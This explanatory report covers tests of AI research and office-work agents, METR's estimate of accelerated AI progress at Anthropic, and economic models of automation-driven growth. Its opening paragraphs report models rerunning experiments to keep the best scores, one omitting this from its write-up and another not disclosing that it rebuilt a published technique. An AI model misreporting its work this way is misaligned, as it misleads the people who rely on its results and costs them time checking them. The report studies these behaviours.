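Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by repeatedly running nearly identical experiments and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so this works even for a useless method. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out. The extra computation raised the reported scores without improving the method, and people had to spend time finding that out.

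Exposure to the published technique helped the models less than one might expect. By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of it, and did not disclose this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several poor experiments. Fable 5 could not match the original paper's score even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So the models had trouble getting ideas to work as well as coming up with them.

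The other test, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), looked at less well-defined research. It used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each paper, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the main question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments, and full use of the internet. The team that wrote the original then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

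They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, but the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were poor. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

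More money would not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent, though their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also asked other AI systems dozens of times to review their drafts. These AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to the paper and carrying on. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another test of research agents, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck.

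Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew a machine had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account of the study by two of its leaders, acknowledges that both are known for doubting explosive AI progress. A reader added that the study tested the software around the model as much as the model itself. Kirgis and colleagues had partly addressed this by repeating one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared.

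These objections might explain a narrow rejection, but not scores of 2 and 1. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, some of which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test.

### Tests of paid work

Several groups have tested AI on ordinary paid work, and the results depend heavily on how much of the job the test includes. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals compare the model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched it in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert nearly half the time. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete freelance projects such as animations and architectural designs. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept.

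Models have improved greatly since then, but the difference between the two scores is still informative. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files and produces one piece of work, whereas a freelance project can take days and involve many files, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result.

The most recent of these tests, from October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher had tried to hand over his own job to AI, which failed every task.

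Models that score 65% may save less than 65% of the work. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If a model's draft meets two-thirds of the requirements, the employee might spend two hours finding the mistakes and four fixing them, and so save four hours. If the mistake is in the choice of data, the employee may have to start again and save nothing.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary benchmarks make AI look more useful than this. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that separate new models from old ones, without comparing either to people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. And some developers train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

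### Answers that a computer can check

The usual explanation for this uneven record is that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. (Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the Kirgis study.)

An automatic check helps in training because a model can attempt a problem thousands of times while a program rewards the attempts that pass, a method called reinforcement learning. With a reliable check, more computation allows more practice. If people have to grade each attempt, the number of available graders limits the practice instead.

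A check also helps when the trained model is in use, because it can filter out bad attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one correct solution, and a perfect check would show the user only correct ones. If the check instead wrongly accepts one in 20 bad solutions, it will accept about one good solution and five bad ones from every 100 attempts. More attempts would then yield more accepted solutions without raising the share that are correct, so someone would still have to sort through them.

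Epoch AI's research test does not fit this explanation very well, because the models failed even though a computer could calculate the score. The difference may be in how many resources a check takes and how exact it is. Lean can check a proof with little computation, and a valid proof passes every time. Checking a training technique requires training a model with it, which takes many GPU-hours and gives a slightly different score on each run. A budget of 3,000 GPU-hours allows few such tests, and the noise in the scores can mislead the agent or its reader. So it would be more accurate to say that AI does best where checks are exact and take few resources, which is not the case in most of science or business.

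The mathematics results also make it hard to argue that machines simply lack creativity, since nobody had known how to prove those theorems. Even the Kirgis researchers disagree about this. Some think their agents were uncreative, while others think the agents had good ideas but got stuck on an early view of the problem and could not use criticism.

It is not clear whether the gap is closing, because AI is improving at both kinds of task. Leech and colleagues point out that five years ago, AI systems struggled with the word problems that children solve at school. Mantell and Stewart report that in the video game Slay the Spire, where a win is easy to recognize, the best models went from struggling to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty in six months. But AI also improved quickly at office tasks, from failing every one in a February trial to meeting 65% of the requirements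 in an October trial, although the two trials used different tasks. Owen and Bye call progress in AI research "exceptionally fast" and say that recent models do far better on their test than models would have a year ago.

Scores could also mislead here because they cannot rise past 100%, so the gap between scores on the two kinds of task will shrink even if AI's real ability in mathematics keeps pulling ahead. A better measure would be how long AI takes to go from mastering the checkable version of a job to doing the whole job. Researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tests with each new generation of models to measure this, and they have only just begun.

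The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study recognized bad research, so developers might be able to close the gap by using such reviewers' judgements as a reward in training. But those reviewers rejected every draft. A model can't learn the difference between a poor paper and a good one from a reviewer that rejects everything, so developers would first need to show that AI reviewers can also recognize good research.

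### When more agents help

Copies of a model are most useful on separate pieces of work, or in a search where a good answer is easy to recognize, as in the Navier–Stokes case.

Shared errors limit this kind of search differently from a vote among copies. In the example above, 500 attempts almost always solved the problem because each attempt had its own 1% chance. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 2% chance on half of all problems and no chance on the other half, because every copy has the same blind spot. The average success rate is still 1%, but 500 attempts will solve almost every problem in the first half and none in the second. Even a million attempts would not raise the total above 50%. At that point the money is better spent on a larger training run or a different model.

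Coordinating agents also gets harder as their number grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but 10,000 form about 50 million, so they cannot all read each other's work. A person or program has to divide up the problem, pass on useful findings and stop other agents from repeating a failed approach. If each step depends on the one before, extra agents have to wait for the earlier step to finish.

OpenAI seems to have needed swarms less as its models improved. According to OpenAI, a single agent, given a single prompt, produced almost all of the 372 October results (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). An earlier set of ten solutions used only about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. These problems were different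 from the ones the 10,000 agents worked on, and perhaps easier, so the comparison isn't clean. But the results fit the idea that one better agent can replace many weaker ones.

### How much faster is AI research going?

An agent that fails to run a research project alone can still speed up the people who do. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for this effect. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that they took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

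METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on how the data are analysed, and other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. The difference may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that data on newer, unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about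 1.7 times to 1.9.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that larger training runs do not explain the speed-up. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though they call this very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. The researchers think other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

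AI helps most with the parts of research that are easy to check, such as writing code and making existing systems more efficient. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code a day to its systems as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

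A twofold speed-up is possible even if agents fail at open-ended research. If agents did half of a project a hundred times faster and people did the other half at their old speed, the project would take 50.5% as long, making it about twice as fast. *AI as Normal Technology* uses the same reasoning to argue that AI progress may soon reach limits. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

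If METR is right, the computation used to run models is already producing progress in AI, which is the first step in the theory of recursive self-improvement. This surprised some people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has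 passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. Mowshowitz notes that the removed material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that it found none. They also cannot check how METR arrived at 80%. The published figures come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and they do not show whether Anthropic's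 models are improving any faster at the kind of research that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Even full publication might not resolve these questions, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to put it together.

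## How large an economic input is cognitive labour?

AI research employs very few people, so speeding it up matters to the wider economy mainly if machines can also do the cognitive work of people in other jobs. Estimates of how large an input that work is usually start from what workers earn.

The International Labour Organization estimates that workers received 52.4% of world income in 2024, down from 53% ten years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share for US businesses outside farming at just under 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher figure, 60%, as the conventional value for the United States. The figures differ partly because statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for work and how much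 is a return on the van and tools.

### How much of that work is thinking?

No statistical office measures cognitive labour separately, so researchers use stand-ins. The best known, from the pandemic, is the share of jobs that can be done at home. In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used surveys of what each occupation involves to rule out those that can't, such as those whose workers mostly work outdoors or hardly ever use email. They estimated that 37% of US jobs could be done at home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. The share of jobs was lower in poorer countries, and below 25% in Mexico and Turkey, so the worldwide share must be well below the American one.

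Many jobs mix remote tasks with others, so Matthew Barnett, in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, classified individual tasks rather than whole jobs. He found that people could do about a third of US work tasks remotely. Korinek and colleagues define cognitive work much more broadly, counting all management, professional, sales and office jobs. Their unemployment figures imply that this group makes up about 61% of the US labour force. The table converts each estimate into a share of national income, using a labour share of 60% and assuming average pay where the estimate does not cover wages.

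| What counts as cognitive labour | Share of US work | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people could do remotely | About a third of tasks | 20% |
| Jobs that people could do entirely from home | 37% of jobs, 46% of wages | 28% |
| Management, professional, sales and office jobs | About 61% of jobs | 37% |

The narrow definitions leave out a lot of thinking. They exclude a surgeon's diagnosis, because the surgeon has to be in the hospital, and a plumber's reasoning about where a leak comes from. The widest definition includes work that isn't thinking, since the standard US categories for these jobs include nurses and cashiers. None of the three covers unpaid thinking, such as planning a family's finances, which lies largely outside GDP.

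Even the lowest figure is large compared with the inputs that earlier technologies supplied. Americans spend about 6% of GDP on energy in a typical recent year. Trammell and Korinek's 2023 review of the economic theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (since revised), put the income share of all natural resources below 5%, and US spending on information-processing equipment below 2% of GDP. Cognitive labour's share is therefore three to six times as large as spending on energy and more than ten times as large as spending on computing.

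Economists can use these shares to estimate how much output rises when an input becomes more plentiful. If an input earns 28% of income, 1% more of it raises output by about 0.28%. Applying this rule to very large changes is risky, but it shows the difference in scale between inputs. A thousandfold increase in an input with a share of 2% would raise output by 15% (1,000^0.02 = 1.15). For a share of 6%, the gain would be 51%. The same increase in cognitive labour would raise output fourfold on the narrowest definition, sevenfold on the middle one and thirteenfold on the widest. Weak links, the tasks that machines cannot do, would make all these gains smaller.

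Physical labour earns about as much as cognitive labour, so calling cognitive labour "uniquely large" is too strong. Machines have already taken over one input of this size, farm work. Farms employed around 40% of American workers in 1900, and farming now produces less than 1% of US GDP, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out. Income per person grew at about 2% a year throughout. People wanted only so much food, so they spent a smaller share of their income on it as it got cheaper. The workers who left farms went to factories and offices. If cognitive labour followed the same pattern, AI could replace a third of the economy's work without changing the growth rate.

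### Labour that a factory can build

The stronger economic argument is about what happens when a country can build more labour. Economists often describe output with the equation

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a),

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent a is capital's share of income, or 0.4 if workers get 60%. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 32% (2^0.4 = 1.32).

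An economy might produce 100 a year with capital worth 300, invest a quarter of its output, and lose 5% of its capital to wear each year. In the first year it would invest 25 and lose 15, so capital would grow to 310 and output to 101.3. If the workforce and technology stayed the same, growth would then fade, because each new machine would have fewer people to run it and the cost of replacing worn-out machines would keep rising. Output could never pass 141, the level at which replacements would use up all the investment.

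Real economies avoid this ceiling because technology improves. If A grows by 1.2% a year, output in this example eventually grows at a steady 2% a year, the long-run American rate.

If machines can do all the work, a firm that wants more labour can build it, so labour becomes another form of capital and the equation simplifies to Y = A × K. Trammell and Korinek interpret A here as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Doubling capital then doubles output, so growth doesn't slow down. If A also rises because machines do research, growth gets faster every year.

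The table shows all three versions of the economy, each starting with output of 100 and capital of 300. In the third, research raises A by 5% a year.

| Version of the economy | Growth in the first year | Growth in the 30th year | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are needed, and technology stays the same | 1.3% | 0.4% | 125 |
| Machines do all the work, and technology stays the same | 3.3% | 3.3% | 267 |
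| Machines do all the work, and A rises 5% a year | 8.5% | 36% | About 17,800 |

In the ordinary economy, the same 5% improvement in A would bring growth of about 8% a year, and the rate would stay there.

Growth in the second row no longer fades, but at 3.3% a year it is surprisingly modest. The rate equals the investment share times A, minus wear, and A starts at only a third, so capital takes three years to produce its own value. With the same investment and wear, growth of 30% a year would require an A of 1.4. The speed of growth therefore depends on how cheaply firms can build a machine worker, as well as on whether one exists.

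MacAskill and Moorhouse think machine workers would be cheap enough to pay for themselves quickly. They imagine a $100,000 robot that replaces someone earning $50,000 a year. It works nearly around the clock, about five times as many hours as the person, so it does $250,000 of work a year and costs perhaps $25,000 to run. It would pay for itself in less than six months. But this calculation uses today's wages, and a large number of such robots would push down the price of the work they do. Their other example does not depend on wages. If an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are doing so at any time, their number doubles about every two and a half years, which is growth of 32% a year.

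Land, minerals and energy could also slow growth, because nobody can build more land. Trammell and Korinek handle this with a formula that also shows what partial automation would do. Let s be the combined income share of everything that people can build more of. In the long run these things grow as fast as output, so output grows at the rate

g = (growth of A) ÷ (1 − s).

With capital at 40% of income and A growing by 1.2% a year, the formula gives today's growth rate of 2%. If machines did all the work and natural resources kept 5% of income, capital's share would be 95% and growth would be 24% a year. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that full automation would raise the growth rate by more than an order of magnitude. They don't expect resources to run short soon, since sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as the world uses it. But the formula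 assumes that other inputs can gradually replace natural resources. If they cannot, the owners of the scarce resource end up with nearly all the income and growth stalls.

The same formula gives a much smaller result for cognitive labour alone. If machines did all the thinking and people still did all the physical work, growth would rise from 2% a year to 3.0% on the narrowest definition in the first table, 3.7% on the middle one and 5.1% on the widest. Each increase would be historic, but none would be tenfold. AGI that could do only cognitive tasks would not bring explosive growth by this route unless it also led to capable robots or made A grow much faster.

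Growth could be higher for a few years while the automation is under way. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15% that year. GDP is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share has fallen from 60% to 45%. In their modest scenario, GDP is 1.6% higher. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults on what they expected AI to be able to do and how widely they expected people to use it. The median answers implied a GDP about 8% higher.

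### Is AI's research effort really growing 500 times faster?

Research is the only kind of cognitive labour that raises A, so automating it could matter far more than its small share of income suggests. This is a reason to look closely at MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's.

They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the same chips can run ten times as many copies a year later. The computing power available to run models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the AI workforce grows about 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, so the AI workforce's annual growth rate is at least 600 times as high.

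The third step is the weak one, because the ratio of two growth percentages depends on the period over which growth is measured. In this calculation, the AI workforce grows by about 31% over one month and the human one by 0.33%, a ratio of 94. Over ten years, the ratio is in the hundreds of trillions. Comparing doubling times avoids this problem. The AI workforce would double every 11 weeks and the human one every 18 years, so the AI workforce would grow about 82 times as fast.

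The first step also overstates growth because it counts better chips twice, in the fall in prices and in the growth in computing power. If we replace the tenfold gain with the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the AI workforce grows 7.5-fold a year, 51 times as fast as the human one. With Zhu's much slower fall in prices, it still grows 37 times as fast.

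So 500 is an exaggeration, but most of the argument does not depend on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Effort would have to double about once a year, which is far slower than any of these estimates. If incomes kept pace with technology, fitting a century of 2% annual growth into ten years would mean growth of 22% a year.

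They are wrong, however, that total research labour would still grow far more rapidly than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. Dividing annual growth of 2,400% by 100 gives 24%, well above 4%. But if each doubling took 100 times as long, the AI workforce would double every 21 or 22 years, more slowly than the human one does now.

The size of the AI workforce today is even less certain than its growth. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Other estimates of the brain's computing power are up to a thousand times higher, which would reduce that number to as few as 10,000.

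### When growth becomes explosive

More researchers will not speed up growth for long if discoveries get harder at the same pace. Economists write this as

growth of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β,

where R is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent λ is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.75, a hundred times the effort produces about 32 times the progress.

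When people do the research, R can grow only as fast as the number of researchers. When machines do it, R can grow with the economy, and that closes a loop. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and more machines do more research. Trammell and Korinek show that growth keeps accelerating if

λ ÷ (1 − s) > β,

where s is again the share of production that machines and other capital carry out. The left side is the strength of the loop, and β is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. If the drag is stronger, the loop dies out.

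Estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which most of these papers use, put λ at about a third of β for the economy as a whole. Growth then explodes only if s is more than two-thirds. Capital's share is about 40% today, so machines would have to take over all research and a little under half of all other work. Adding cognitive labour to capital brings s to 60% on the narrowest definition in the first table, 68% on the middle one and 77% on the widest. It is therefore uncertain whether automating all cognitive labour would be enough, because the answer depends on what counts as cognitive.

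*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software helps chip research, for instance, and better chips help software research. Growth explodes if these technological loops, combined with the economic loop in which higher output finances more research, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns across all the sectors together. A sector can therefore take part in an explosion even if its own feedback loop is too weak to sustain one alone.

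In their simulation, machines do all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model's growth rate becomes infinite within six years. Korinek, one of the co-authors, told Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that full automation of AI research could bring a growth explosion even sooner, "within as little as three years". He also said that AI was not yet visible in the big macroeconomic figures.

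Korinek's other 2026 paper, with Jones, finds that AI has only a tiny effect on research. This result differs from the earlier one because the model does not let AI improve AI. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, and the increase in research effort by that year would add only about 10% in the long run. The model leaves out most of the feedback loop between AI and research. The economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research, physical tasks hold the research back, and new ideas do not make AI any better, because the scenario sets AI's progress in advance. Korinek and colleagues say that their estimate is probably a lower bound and that the model cannot produce an explosion.

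### Ideas that get harder to find

Bloom and his colleagues found that the effective number of researchers in the world grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced no faster. Trammell and Korinek see this as a strong reason to doubt that automating research alone would be enough. In their strictest case, production still depends so heavily on people that output can grow only as fast as the workforce and its technology together allow. Automating research then raises long-run technological growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows 1% a year. Before that, growth could be very fast for a while, because little of the economy's capital now goes into computing and much more could move there.

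Machines might find new ideas more easily than Bloom's figures suggest. Some of the apparent difficulty may have arisen because the average researcher became less able as more people became researchers, which would not happen with copies of the best model. The economists Ekerdt and Wu allow for this and estimate that λ is about three-fifths of β. In the condition for explosive growth, that lowers the required s from two-thirds to 40%, which capital already has. Large AI systems might also duplicate less work than separate people do, or combine more ideas at once.

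Diminishing returns have also been unusually weak in the fields that matter most to AI. λ appears to be about five times β in chips, and also above β in software. At these ratios, research could sustain its own acceleration even if machines did no other work. But the figure for chips assumes that the industry gained nothing from advances in other fields, such as optics and chemistry. If it did gain from them, its own researchers achieved less than the estimate implies.

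Trammell and Korinek discuss two further obstacles that more computation might not remove. Useful research may need information that only a working economy produces, such as how customers use a product or where a factory breaks down. And companies invest in an invention because they expect to profit from it until someone produces a better one. If better ones arrived every few weeks, few companies would pay to develop them.

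### Research needs experiments as well as thought

Research depends on physical work as well as thinking, and a chemist who thought a million times as fast would still have to wait for reactions to finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to estimate how much this limits progress. Labour makes up about 70% of research spending in the United States, so they model research effort with an exponent of 0.7 on thinking and 0.3 on laboratories and physical work. Reaching ten times today's rate of progress with no more laboratories would then take about 80 times as much thinking, compared with about 22 times if thinking were the only input. To be safe, they assume that physical limits raise the total increase needed for a century of progress in a decade from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their forecasts of AI research effort are still well above that.

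They add that researchers with unlimited time could get much more out of each experiment, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Fields that need few experiments could also advance so fast that they make up for slow progress in the others.

Their formula gives laboratories too little weight. With an exponent of 0.7, a million times as much thinking in the same laboratories would produce about 16,000 times as much research. That may be plausible in mathematics, but in drug development it would mean that enough thought could replace nearly all trials on patients. Rapid progress in one field also does not always make up for slow progress in another, because the faster field's products get cheaper and it becomes a smaller part of the economy, as farming did. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this problem in a footnote.

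In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a less favourable model suggested by Philip Trammell. In it, progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, because the work that many researchers can share runs out first, leaving experiments that must be done one after another. Ten million times the effort would then raise technological growth from 1.5% a year today to about 20%. That is more than a tenfold increase, but the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Once they include that, they write, "the case no longer seems clear".

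### An economy that runs on compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist who advises Anthropic, asks what happens after these obstacles are gone. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can eventually do any kind of work, including physical work through robots, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" work if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, such as producing energy or advancing science. He calls the rest "supplementary", and his possible examples include hospitality, literature and academic economics.

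He proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, the amount would stay fixed while everything else grew, and moving some compute there would raise output. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute that it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's output. Afterwards they simply add to it, so the economy no longer needs people in order to grow.

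Each worker then earns the cost of the compute that could do the same work. Wages stay above zero because compute is always worth something, and Restrepo finds that on average they are higher than before AGI. But they stop rising with the economy. The labour share is at most H ÷ (Q + H), so it falls towards zero as Q grows and H stays the same.

Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how soon that might happen. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at between 10^15 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, it would match the brains' combined capacity in 8 to 13 years. The labour share could then be at most half, provided that people had worked out how to do every job with that much compute.

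Fortune (2026) presented Restrepo's paper as an argument that most jobs are not important enough to automate. Restrepo does write that much of today's work "may never be automated", but people would keep doing this work because so many workers were available for it that their pay was lower than the cost of the compute. His result on average wages depends on the assumption that the compute needed for each job eventually stops falling. As long as better algorithms keep reducing it, they also reduce the most that anyone can earn by doing that job. Trammell and Korinek consider the effect on wages uncertain, and show that scarce land could hold wages down even if technology raised the productivity of workers and machines equally.

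Restrepo is more cautious about growth than Davidson and his colleagues. In his model, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, and automated science can keep technology advancing even while the population shrinks, but growth does not explode. That conclusion depends on his assumption that the growth of compute is given. Compute can more than triple in a year today because it is such a small part of the economy. If it became most of the economy, it could grow only as fast as the economy could build chips and power stations, so the growth rate would again depend on how quickly machines can build more machines.

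## How far do the tasks that AI cannot do limit growth?

Restrepo asks what happens once compute can do every kind of work. Until then, people will have to do some of it, and many economists expect that part to limit growth. Suppose a café has ten bread rolls and unlimited free cheese. It can still sell only ten cheese rolls. It could put more cheese in each and perhaps charge a little more, but it needs more bread to earn much more.

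Economists would call the bread a weak link. A famous example is the rubber seals, called O-rings, that turned brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, says the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model of economic development. In his slides from May 2026, Jones applies the idea to the iPhone. Somebody has to design, make, market and sell the phone and look after the customers, and failure at any one of these steps can destroy much of its value.

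### The formula

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, inputs work only in fixed proportions, like one roll per sandwich. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of another. Weak links exist when σ is below 1.

Suppose that output Y combines F, the tasks that are about to become free and unlimited, with R, all the rest:

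Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × F^((σ−1)/σ) + b × R^((σ−1)/σ),

where a and b reflect how important each group is. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of income. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as F grows without limit. If the free tasks used to earn a share s of income, only 1 − s of the sum is left. Solving for Y shows that output rises by the factor

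(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5, this factor is 1 ÷ (1 − s). Software is about 2% of the US economy, so free and unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer. If tasks that now earn 40% of income became free and unlimited, output would rise by 67%. If σ were 0.8 instead, output would be 7.7 times as large. The table gives the factor for other cases.

| Share of income earned by the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
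|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 40% | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.67 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this formula to estimate the gain if AI did all cognitive work without limit. They assume that cognitive labour earns a third of GDP and that σ is 0.3, and get less than 20%. In the article that Conversable Economist summarizes, Jones assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and gets 19%, which matches the table if σ is 0.2.

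These gains are surprisingly small for an infinite increase in cognitive labour. In the earlier calculation, a thousandfold increase raised output sevenfold, with cognitive labour's share of income at 28% and σ in effect equal to 1. With the same share and a σ of 0.3, even an infinite increase would raise output by only 15%.

However, the formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, as if the people who used to do the automated work did nothing afterwards. Suppose a third of the economy's work became free and the workers who had done it were worth as much in their new jobs as in their old ones. The output of the remaining tasks would rise by half, and at a σ of 0.3 the total gain would be about 78% instead of 19%. The 78% figure is an upper bound, because an accountant who retrains as an electrician takes years to become a good one and needs a van and tools. Jones and Tonetti do let workers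 move between tasks in their full model.

### Estimating σ

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.8 turns a gain of 24% into a nearly eightfold rise, so σ matters more than the exact share of cognitive labour. Nobody can observe σ directly, so economists estimate a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, from how firms respond when wages change relative to the cost of machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of many such studies that argues for a value of 0.3, a recent paper that finds 0.4–0.5, and another that finds 0.5–0.7.

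They treat these estimates as upper limits because a firm can also respond to higher wages by moving a task from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. They therefore chose 0.3, which is at the low end of the estimates.

Their other evidence is the share of income paid for computers. If σ were above 1, that share would have kept growing as computing got cheaper. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in US private business during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

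In Jones and Tonetti's model, a technology's share of income grows while it takes over new tasks and shrinks as it gets cheaper at tasks it already does. Computing went through both phases. The fast rise in spending on AI, even as its price collapses, therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is different. AI would look like an exception only if its share of income kept rising after it had stopped spreading to new work.

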